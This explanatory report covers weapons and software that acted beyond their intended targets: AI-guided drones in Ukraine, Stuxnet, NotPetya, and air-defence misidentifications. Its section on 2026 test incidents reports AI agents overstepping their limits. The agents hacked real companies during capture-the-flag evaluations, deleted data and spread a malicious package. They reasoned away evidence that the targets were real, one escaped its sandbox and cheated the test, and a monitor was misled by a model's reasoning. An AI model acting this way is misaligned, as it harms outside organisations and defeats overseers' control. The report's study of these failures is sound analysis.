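On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, flew at a petrol station in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Seven weeks later, Kramer reported in The New York Times that Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators believed no pilot had guided the drone (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026).

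*NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news site Meduza, lists their evidence, some of which came from wreckage and some from the attack itself.

| What the Ukrainians found | What they inferred | How well the inference holds |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras but no antennas on the drones | No pilot was steering | Well, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either |
| About six drones in the group, none sending radio signals | No pilot was steering | Well, with the same reservation |
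| Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars | Software on board made the targeting decisions | Poorly on its own, because the module could have been there only for navigation |
| Terrain images stored on an unencrypted module | The drone followed landmarks to stay on course | Very well |
| Code showing which objects the software had learned to recognise and attack, propane tanks among them | The drone was choosing a propane tank for itself | Well as to what it could do, less well as to what it did that day |

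The code matters most, because the other findings only rule out a pilot or show how the drone navigated. But outsiders cannot check what Ukrainian officials say the code contained. It is also unclear from published accounts whether the readable module came from the drone that killed three people or from another in the attack. The officials showed reporters the remains of two drones, and Nvidia, the American chipmaker, confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. The wreckage of the lethal drone does not appear in the newspaper's report. Because that drone hit a wall, its intended target is uncertain, and Kramer says only that propane tanks were the most likely one.

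Experts also described the weapon differently. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool" trained in virtual reality to track certain objects. Both descriptions can be correct, depending on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, people chose it before launch and the software only chose where to hit it, which is close to terminal guidance. If the target was a propane tank, the software chose it and the drone was an autonomous weapon. The drone Beskrestnov described, which looks for the first warehouse in some direction, would be a clearer example of an autonomous weapon.

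The strike shows no sign of mission creep. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its experimental drones at military recruitment centres and at pumps and propane tanks in petrol stations. If so, people decided to attack a civilian site, and the drone carried out the order badly. Autonomy may still have caused deaths, because a pilot watching the video might have steered round the building, or turned away on seeing Bubynets run. But a pilot might also have carried on and hit the propane.

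Export controls have not kept the hardware out of Russia. Nvidia does not sell the module there but admits that resellers do. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found another of these modules, made in March 2025, in a new Russian cruise missile.

### Bakhmut in 2024 and Libya in 2020

Ukraine may have let software choose human targets two years earlier. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a test that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, had described at a press event. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut with no link to an operator. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy on the mode they were in: "Everything it sees will be killed." Pilots then flew other drones over the area and counted "a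 couple of soldiers, one truck".

A drone ordered to attack everything in an area can hardly exceed its mandate except by leaving that area. The mandate itself was the danger, because the drone would have targeted a wounded or surrendering soldier, or a lost Ukrainian patrol, just as it would a Russian gun crew.

Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for the test, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government has not confirmed them and probably won't. He also has a commercial reason to make them, since Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, and that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules. Small Wars Journal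 dates the test to mid-2024, but Komersant Ukrainian places it during Ukraine's counteroffensive, which had ended the year before. His account is more believable because he described something that Ukraine's present rules forbid, and because the result he gave was modest for a sales pitch. The test probably took place, but nobody outside Ukraine can check it.

If it did, the drones performed poorly. Two soldiers and a truck would account for at most three successful attacks out of ten, and perhaps only one if the soldiers were in the truck. CSIS puts the success rate at 70 to 80 per cent for drones that navigate by themselves to targets people have chosen. Ten drones are too few for a firm comparison, and nobody knows how many targets were in the area. One academic who spoke to New Scientist nevertheless thought the test must have shown the military value of keeping a human in the loop.

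The evidence from Libya is thinner. The 2021 United Nations report on the Kargu-2 attributed the attacks on the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops to uncrewed combat aircraft or autonomous weapons, without separating the two. It said the autonomous weapons had a "fire, forget and find" capability, but it did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target or mention anyone killed by one. STM, the manufacturer, replied that an operator has to approve each attack.

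Zaporizhzhia is much better documented than either of the other cases, mainly because some of the Russian drones failed to explode. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous drones may leave investigators with no operator's log and no video. In Zaporizhzhia, the stored code partly made up for their absence. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it. Russia could do the same, and investigators might then be unable to read the code.

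### Ukraine's rules and what both sides now do

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media. But the same article says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, and CSIS found no definition of them in Ukrainian law. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to loosen the ministry's rule.

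Ukraine has already tested drones that seem to go beyond the rule. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports an interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister. Fedorov described a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine has used it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but has not mass-produced it. Meduza found no reports of deaths from these tests. The government has not explained how the tests fit the rule. It may exempt trials, or it may count a person's choice of area as verification. Either interpretation would let autonomous attacks spread without a change to the written rule.

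In September, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence repeated in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that a human still decides on each strike, and Ukrainian soldiers said the same in October in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026). The ministry's statement came just after it tested guidance software from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, and the ministry recommended buying their systems. The ministry's account does not mention any civilian vehicles that the software had to distinguish from the armoured one. That omission would matter much more if the same software later chose targets than if a pilot always chose them.

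Terminal guidance has become common. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, a small fraction of the nearly 2 million it built that year. The ministry says successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, though it gives no totals.

It is harder to establish how many drones choose their own targets. In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) described a race that neither army had won. Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that the drones she studied still lacked automatic decision-making. By September Beskrestnov thought Russia had pulled ahead. He said Russia had put AI on the Molniya, its cheapest drone, along the entire front, while Ukraine had started earlier but still had only prototypes. As a government adviser he has reason to press for faster work, and some of the AI he describes may be used only for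 navigation. Still, he says AI-guided drones attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, so by his account Russia took only a few months to go from those attacks to using AI along the whole front.

### The military case and the objections

Jamming is the main reason to make drones autonomous, but pilots are also scarce, and Russia's Rubicon drone unit prioritises killing them. A drone that needs no pilot can take off from farther back, and one operator can launch several. CSIS found that soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, and that one or two self-navigating drones could do a job that used to take eight or nine. CSIS reports success rates rising from 10–20 per cent, while Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports a smaller improvement, with accuracy rising from 30–50 per cent to about 80 per cent. CSIS relied on interviews with soldiers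 and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting a large improvement.

These are powerful reasons for a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy. "Robots and drones should be doing the fighting wherever possible," Fedorov said, to keep Ukrainian soldiers alive. But most of the benefits come from software that navigates and keeps the drone on a target its pilot has chosen. Letting the software choose the target helps only when the pilot loses the link to the drone before finding one, or when there are too few pilots to search for targets.

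The case for autonomy is easiest to accept for interceptors, which chase other drones. The developer Yaroslav Azhnyuk argues in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a computer can see an incoming drone sooner than a person and manoeuvre faster. The incoming drone has nobody on board, so an interceptor that hits the right target kills no one directly. But the BBC found Ukrainian developers wary of defences that rely entirely on AI. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are uneasy about autonomous weapons in general, especially if false alarms could lead to friendly fire.

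Some experts even argue that weapons should be required to carry AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb falls without any check on what it will hit. This is a good argument for software that can cancel an attack, but not for the mode Kokhanovskyy described, which had no category for things it should not attack.

Critics doubt that the software can tell targets apart. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots spotted. Missing a tank doesn't harm bystanders, but developers may be tempted to reduce misses by lowering the confidence the software needs to identify a target, which produces more false alarms. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, said that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That figure alone is not enough to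 work out how often a drone would attack the right target.

Suppose a drone passes over one tank and twenty civilian vehicles, and its software recognises 80 per cent of tanks but mistakes 5 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. On average, it will correctly identify 0.8 tanks and mistake one civilian vehicle for a tank, so more than half of the vehicles it identifies as tanks will be civilian. With only two civilian vehicles, that share falls to about one in nine. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why software that works tolerably on a battlefield with few civilians could be dangerous in a city. Enemy decoys can increase the share of errors further.

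Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that the American company Vals AI tested leading AI systems in November and found that they marked civilians, medics and ambulances as targets. The test used large general-purpose models and an AI-generated picture, so it is only weak evidence about the small, specialised models on drones. But it suggests that more capable models alone would not solve the problem.

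Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, also rejects the usual safeguard of keeping a human in the loop. He told UNITED24 Media that it is "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. His objection applies to software that proposes targets for a person to approve, where automation bias is a known danger. It applies less to terminal guidance, since the pilot picks the target before the software does anything. Lawyers also worry about who is accountable for an unlawful attack when nobody chose the target.

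### Whether the war escalated

None of these uses visibly changed the intensity of the war. Far larger conventional attacks followed the Zaporizhzhia strike within weeks. On 24 July, Russia killed ten people and injured about a hundred at a drone demonstration near Kyiv (Hallam, 2026, *Russia hits drone demonstration near Kyiv, killing 10*). Russia also dropped eight glide bombs on Zaporizhzhia within 90 minutes, killing one person and wounding dozens (Novikov, 2026, *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9*). Neither attack depended on a drone choosing its target, and Russia had carried out similar attacks for years.

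Escalation also requires at least one side to notice a threshold and care about it. The Bakhmut test stayed out of public view for two years. Seven weeks passed after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia before the public learned how the drone had worked. People under attack can rarely tell whether a pilot or a program chose them. Autonomy itself may therefore be less likely to provoke retaliation than poison gas, which nobody could mistake for ordinary shelling.

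Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 carried a greater risk because some of the bombers there could deliver nuclear weapons. Ukraine said drones that lost their signal used AI to find and strike the aircraft, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. Russia then bombarded Ukrainian cities and called it retaliation. But Ukraine's leaders had chosen the bombers as targets, and Russia would have had the same grievance if pilots had flown every drone all the way to its target.

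Small Wars Journal expects the danger to come from imitation. If one side sends swarms that attack without human approval, the other will have to automate its defences, and the fighting could then speed up beyond anyone's control. The imitation has clearly begun, as each army is testing what the other is testing. But people have not lost control of the fighting, because most drones still attack targets that people chose, and the autonomous ones are not yet reacting to one another.

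The war in Ukraine is a poor guide to how these drones would affect a crisis, because Russia and Ukraine were already bombing each other's territory and one more wrong target changed little. If two armies had not yet started fighting, a drone sent to attack the first warehouse it saw could give the other side a reason to start. Beskrestnov expects Russia's Shaheds, which can fly hundreds of miles, to start recognising targets by camera before long, and an error at that distance could hit a country that is not at war.

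## Cyber weapons and AI agents that acted outside their intended targets

Investigators in Zaporizhzhia got most of their evidence from Russian drones that failed to explode. Software usually provides more evidence, because analysts can examine a copy of a cyber weapon line by line and AI developers keep transcripts of what their models did. Two cyber weapons and a series of accidents with AI models in 2026 therefore provide some of the clearest evidence of systems that exceeded their mandates through their own operation, without a military or political leader assigning them a new task.

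### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. In 2009 and 2010 it damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, though neither has admitted this.

Stuxnet was written with unusual care to limit what it could damage. It searched for Siemens industrial controllers connected to at least 33 motor drives of two makes, one Finnish and one Iranian, running at the high speeds typical of centrifuges. If it found them, it changed the speed of the motors, which could wreck the centrifuges. On any other computer it did little except try to spread.

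The worm's limits on spreading were much looser. Copies on USB sticks erased themselves after infecting three computers, and the worm had an expiry date of 24 June 2012. By late September 2010, the American security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The oil company Chevron found the worm on its network and reported no damage.

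Accounts differ on how Stuxnet spread so far. In 2012 The New York Times reported that a programming error had let the worm leave Natanz on an engineer's computer. Symantec, however, traced the infections it studied back to five organisations in Iran, which suggests the attackers deliberately infected outside firms in the hope that one would carry the code into a plant with no internet connection. The spread was a malfunction if the newspaper was right, but a side effect the attackers accepted in order to get in if Symantec was right. Either way, the worm's restriction to a specific type of target still worked as it spread more widely. The only physical damage anyone has firmly linked to it was at Natanz, where outside analysts think it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

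Iran probably retaliated for Stuxnet, though it did not go to war. A leaked 2013 memo from the US National Security Agency described Iranian attacks on American banks' websites as a response to Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. If the memo is right, the intended sabotage escalated the cyber conflict. Stuxnet's stray infections broke nothing and gave other governments little reason to respond.

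### NotPetya

NotPetya had no comparable check on what it damaged. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released it through updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies use to file taxes in Ukraine. The malware posed as ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not restore the files. The security company ESET found that about three-quarters of the infections it detected were in Ukraine.

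NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine through the internal networks of companies that did business there. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian accounting software used to deliver the worm, on a computer in its Odesa office. Within hours, Maersk lost the use of computers around the world and had to turn lorries away from its ports. The worm also hit Russian companies, including the state oil firm Rosneft.

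The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. The drug maker Merck lost roughly $870 million, FedEx $400 million, the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain $384 million and Maersk up to $300 million. Those four losses add up to about $2 billion, so most of the total is an estimate of other victims' losses and could be far from accurate.

Nobody outside Russia knows how far its officers meant the NotPetya worm to spread. They may have wanted to punish foreign companies for working in Ukraine, in which case they succeeded. The damage in Russia suggests that they at least failed to predict where the worm would go. They had chosen a target by nationality, but the worm followed network connections that crossed national borders.

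The day after the NotPetya attack in June 2017, NATO's secretary general said that a cyberattack could trigger the alliance's promise of collective defence, but no member asked NATO to invoke it. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, more than seven months after the attack. The United States imposed sanctions that March, and the European Union did so in 2020. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian officers. Russia denied responsibility.

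Restraint was easier because the worm destroyed data without visibly killing anyone, the losses fell mostly on private companies, and the delay gave people time to calm down. Merck's insurers called the attack an act of war to avoid paying its claim, but a New Jersey court ruled in 2022 that their policies' war exclusion did not apply. A physical weapon that crossed a border by mistake would probably make restraint harder, because people would die and the wreckage would be on television the same day.

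### AI models that left their test environments

Stuxnet and NotPetya followed fixed instructions, but an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. In 2026, several agents attacked organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that models had entered real companies' systems during "capture the flag" exercises, which developers use to measure how well a model can hack. In these exercises, the model has to find a piece of secret information on the computers of a fictional organisation. In each confirmed case, the testing firm Irregular ran the exercise, and a configuration error had left a connection to the internet open.

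Google's models entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and that the model stopped once it recognised that its targets were real. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, said that "the model acted appropriately". *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) gives this as the reason Google had not disclosed the incidents earlier. That is a generous standard, since the model had already broken in when it recognised its mistake, and a missile at the same stage would already have hit something.

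Meta's Muse Spark model hacked another company during testing after gaining internet access, which Meta blamed on an error by Irregular. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a report that the model also changed something in the company's internal system. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment.

A closed test environment also failed to contain models from OpenAI, which were capable enough to find a way out. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the Meta case with that of an OpenAI agent that reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on the test.

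Anthropic published the fullest account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September 2026. It covers four incidents involving different versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In all four, the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

| Version of Claude | Why it looked beyond its target | How it explained the real systems | How the incident ended |
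|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | It could not find the secret, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | The company was real but must be part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding, after Claude had downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through a public software library | The library and everything around it were an elaborate simulation | Time ran out, after 15 outside machines had installed its malicious package |
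| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It had reached a sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early Opus 4.6 | It broke its own target by accident | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | It used up its computing allowance, after eight failed attempts to give up |

### The evidence they discounted

Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign of staging even though the date was correct. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model treated them as part of the exercise.

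Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 per cent of it likely came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent of its actions.

Researchers replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which it noted that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without them. Only a direct statement that it was dealing with a live public machine kept it from uploading the package by its original route. A false belief therefore explains only part of its behaviour. The model also tended to carry on with whatever it was already doing.

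Reminders to touch only the systems named in its task also became less effective as Mythos 5 took more steps. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three steps since the reminder.

The problem with Opus 4.7 was different, because it recognised that the company was real, and further proof of this did not change its behaviour. It engaged with the company's system in about 69 per cent of cases, but in only about 23 per cent when a notice on the system forbade access, and in nearly all of those it only read pages or data. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that nobody had, though it had almost never raised the question itself.

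The research model has the best result in the table, but that may be due to chance. When researchers replayed the moment when it had stopped, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of attempts.

### What the developer concluded

In July Anthropic said that the models had believed their instructions, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now also blamed the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, tried to hide evidence or cooperated with each other.

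It found no single cause, but regretted that Mythos 5's training had left out some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. In a simulated repeat of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. The tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. The test environment was also fake, and the newer models did harm only when they had said it was fake.

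Anthropic has an interest in the result of investigating its own product, but its second report was harsher than its first, and METR, an independent evaluator, is now examining the same incidents. The July review found that six of 141,006 runs attacked real organisations, or about one in 23,500. Most accident histories lack such a count. The rate does not apply to a model given both an open connection and an impossible task, because most of the runs probably did not combine the two. The review also missed the fourth incident.

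None of these incidents caused an international crisis. The victims were companies, and the developers or their testing partner explained what had happened, in some cases before the victims noticed. The resulting pressure was domestic. Lawmakers called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" in a letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), and asked for federal rules on testing and containment. An army whose software broke into a rival's command network during a crisis would find it harder to admit it, and the rival would have less reason to believe it was an accident.

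### The drone that did not attack its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London that a simulated drone assigned to destroy missile sites had killed its operator when the operator interfered, and had cut the communications system. The story was untrue, but many people, including reporters, took it as the result of a test.

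Hamilton soon explained that he had described a thought experiment and that nobody had run the simulation, according to Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. He still called the scenario a "plausible outcome". The worry is that a system rewarded only for destroying targets would treat anyone who stops it as an obstacle. That is a reasonable concern about badly chosen goals, but the story is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

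The 2026 incidents are evidence for a less sensational version of this scenario. Anthropic's models continued a task when they should have stopped, but they did not turn against the people running the test. One of the models repeatedly asked to stop.

### Keeping a weapon inside an area

Most current autonomous drones resemble computer worms more than AI agents, because they attack whatever matches a profile and do not reason about their mission. If such a drone drifts out of its area, only the profile can still prevent it from attacking the wrong target. Stuxnet's profile worked because hardly any other site had the same equipment. A military lorry is much easier to confuse with something else, and a profile based on appearance cannot distinguish a propane tank on one side of a border from an identical tank on the other.

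Comparing drones to worms such as NotPetya overstates how far the damage could spread. NotPetya could copy itself without limit, whereas drones that leave their area cannot multiply and have a fixed supply of fuel and explosives. A physical area is also easier to define than a part of the internet, so a simple device, separate from the targeting software, could disarm a drone whenever it left the area. The device would fail if an enemy falsified the drone's position, and it would not stop the drone from attacking the wrong targets inside the area.

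An agent could know its exact location and still misidentify what was there. Claude's instructions gave a description of its surroundings ("no internet access") that turned out to be false, and they set no limit on what it could attack. A commander would make the same mistake by telling a weapon that only enemy troops remain in a town. If families returned, an agent that reasoned like Mythos 5 might mistake their cars for enemy transport. An explicit ban on attacking civilian vehicles would be safer, though the fading reminders suggest that the software would need to repeat it before every attack.

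Supervision may not catch the error if the supervisor relies on the agent's account. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. An officer on the loop, already prone to automation bias, could accept such reasoning just as easily.

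These lessons apply most directly to cyber weapons, since an AI agent sent to attack one country's networks could make the same mistakes Claude made. They also apply to the agents the Pentagon wants for planning and carrying out strikes, but much less to a small drone running image-recognition software.

The most practical remedy is to give the system a reliable way to abandon its task. The Pentagon requires a weapon to break off or ask an operator when it cannot finish as intended, and that rule depends on having such a mechanism. When researchers gave the research model a command for abandoning the exercise without penalty, it used the command every time, within four steps of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had a similar command during its incident, but a configuration error kept it from working.

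## Air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft: Vincennes 1988 and Patriot 2003

An officer who supervises an AI agent may accept its incorrect description of a target because he has no other. Air-defence crews have faced a similar problem for decades. Their computers track many aircraft at once, and a crew may have only a minute or two to decide whether one of them is attacking. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner that their computers had tracked correctly. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, one after a computer misidentified it as a missile and the other after a computer displayed a missile that did not exist.

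### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The US Navy began escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. That May, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The navy then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired on its helicopter. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July holiday.

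The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis recorded the airliner's flight and the buttons the crew pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these recordings with the crew's testimony. Much of that testimony concerns transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Any aircraft can send a Mode III code, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Distances below are in nautical miles.

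| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft over Bandar Abbas, 47 miles away, at 900 feet, sending a Mode III code | They labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as their orders required for any aircraft from Iran |
| 06:48 | 2,500 feet at 44 miles | The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late |
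| 06:49 | About 4,000 feet at 40 miles | They began radio warnings and got no reply |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, still sending only Mode III | The supervisor saw a Mode II code that Iranian F-14s used, and a colleague tagged the aircraft "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | Captain Will Rogers told his superiors he meant to fire at 20 miles. An officer suggested it might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard |
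| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | Rogers held fire because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles | An operator began calling out that it was descending |
| 06:54 | 12,370 feet at 12 miles | Rogers turned the firing key at five seconds past the minute. Two missiles hit the aircraft 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet |

All 290 people on board died. The airliner had climbed steadily from take-off and stayed inside its air corridor.

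The crew of the Vincennes controlled the decision to fire and struggled to make the system launch a missile, so the system did not rush them into firing. A petty officer pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than twenty times, because the officer who had to authorise it had not finished the sequence. That officer pressed "engage" four times before he pressed the button that selected a missile.

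### Why correct data did not prevent the error

Fogarty found a likely cause for the Mode II code. The supervisor had queried the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the equipment's range setting had to be moved by hand to follow the aircraft. He left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment kept picking up replies from the original spot. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and the code probably came from a military aircraft parked at the airport.

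The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on small displays at each console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare that number with an earlier reading. The man calling out the descent may have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. The man believed an F-14 was attacking, so he would have expected it to descend.

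Rogers was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, so he relied on his air-warfare officer, who had the correct altitude on his console but repeated the false report without looking. The officer later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The false belief also affected the crew's memories. Several of them remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

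*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software also contributed to both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents. The Vincennes recordings contain a possible example. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number a nearby ship was using for it. Within minutes, another ship used 4474 for an American aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes called up that number for five seconds. The American aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, but the airliner was flying at about 380. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up the airliner's old number.

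Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably didn't settle the decision, because the report came in the last 20 to 30 seconds and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crist's view is more persuasive, because Rogers had already held fire once when a piece of evidence was missing, and an accurate report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him wait again.

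The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and two of its crew thought it was an airliner. The frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship, because it would pass at a distance, was giving off no radar signals, and would be poorly suited to attacking ships even if it was an F-14. His task was easier than that of the Vincennes's captain, because the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not in a gun battle. But his judgement shows that a captain could consider the available evidence and not expect an attack.

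The recordings are more trustworthy than the verdict, because the American armed forces were investigating themselves and had neither the flight recorder nor Iranian witnesses. Crowe mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle and the airliner's pilots for ignoring the warnings. But the pilots were busy climbing and talking to two sets of controllers, and Fogarty thought they were probably not listening to the distress channel. The warnings also identified the plane only as an "unidentified aircraft" with a given course and speed, so a pilot might not have realised they were meant for him. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters.

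### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is a mobile system of radars and missile launchers that the US Army introduced in 1984, mainly to shoot down aircraft, and later adapted to intercept ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a human in the loop approves each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a human on the loop stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. A mistaken shot at the edge of space would have mattered little in a nuclear war, but Patriot had to work lower down, in skies full of friendly aircraft. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, helped with early studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the army told crews in its first guidance not to use it. After Patriot fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the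 army came to trust the automatic mode, while it cut training and put less experienced people at the controls. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, but the army did not act on the warning.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both airmen.

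The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how each safeguard failed. The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and whether they sent a friendly identification code. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just the few Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's transponder should still have identified it. Ground crew had tested the encrypted code before take-off, but the transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

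The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had little idea what else was flying nearby. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed, but the army had trained them to fire early and trust the system.

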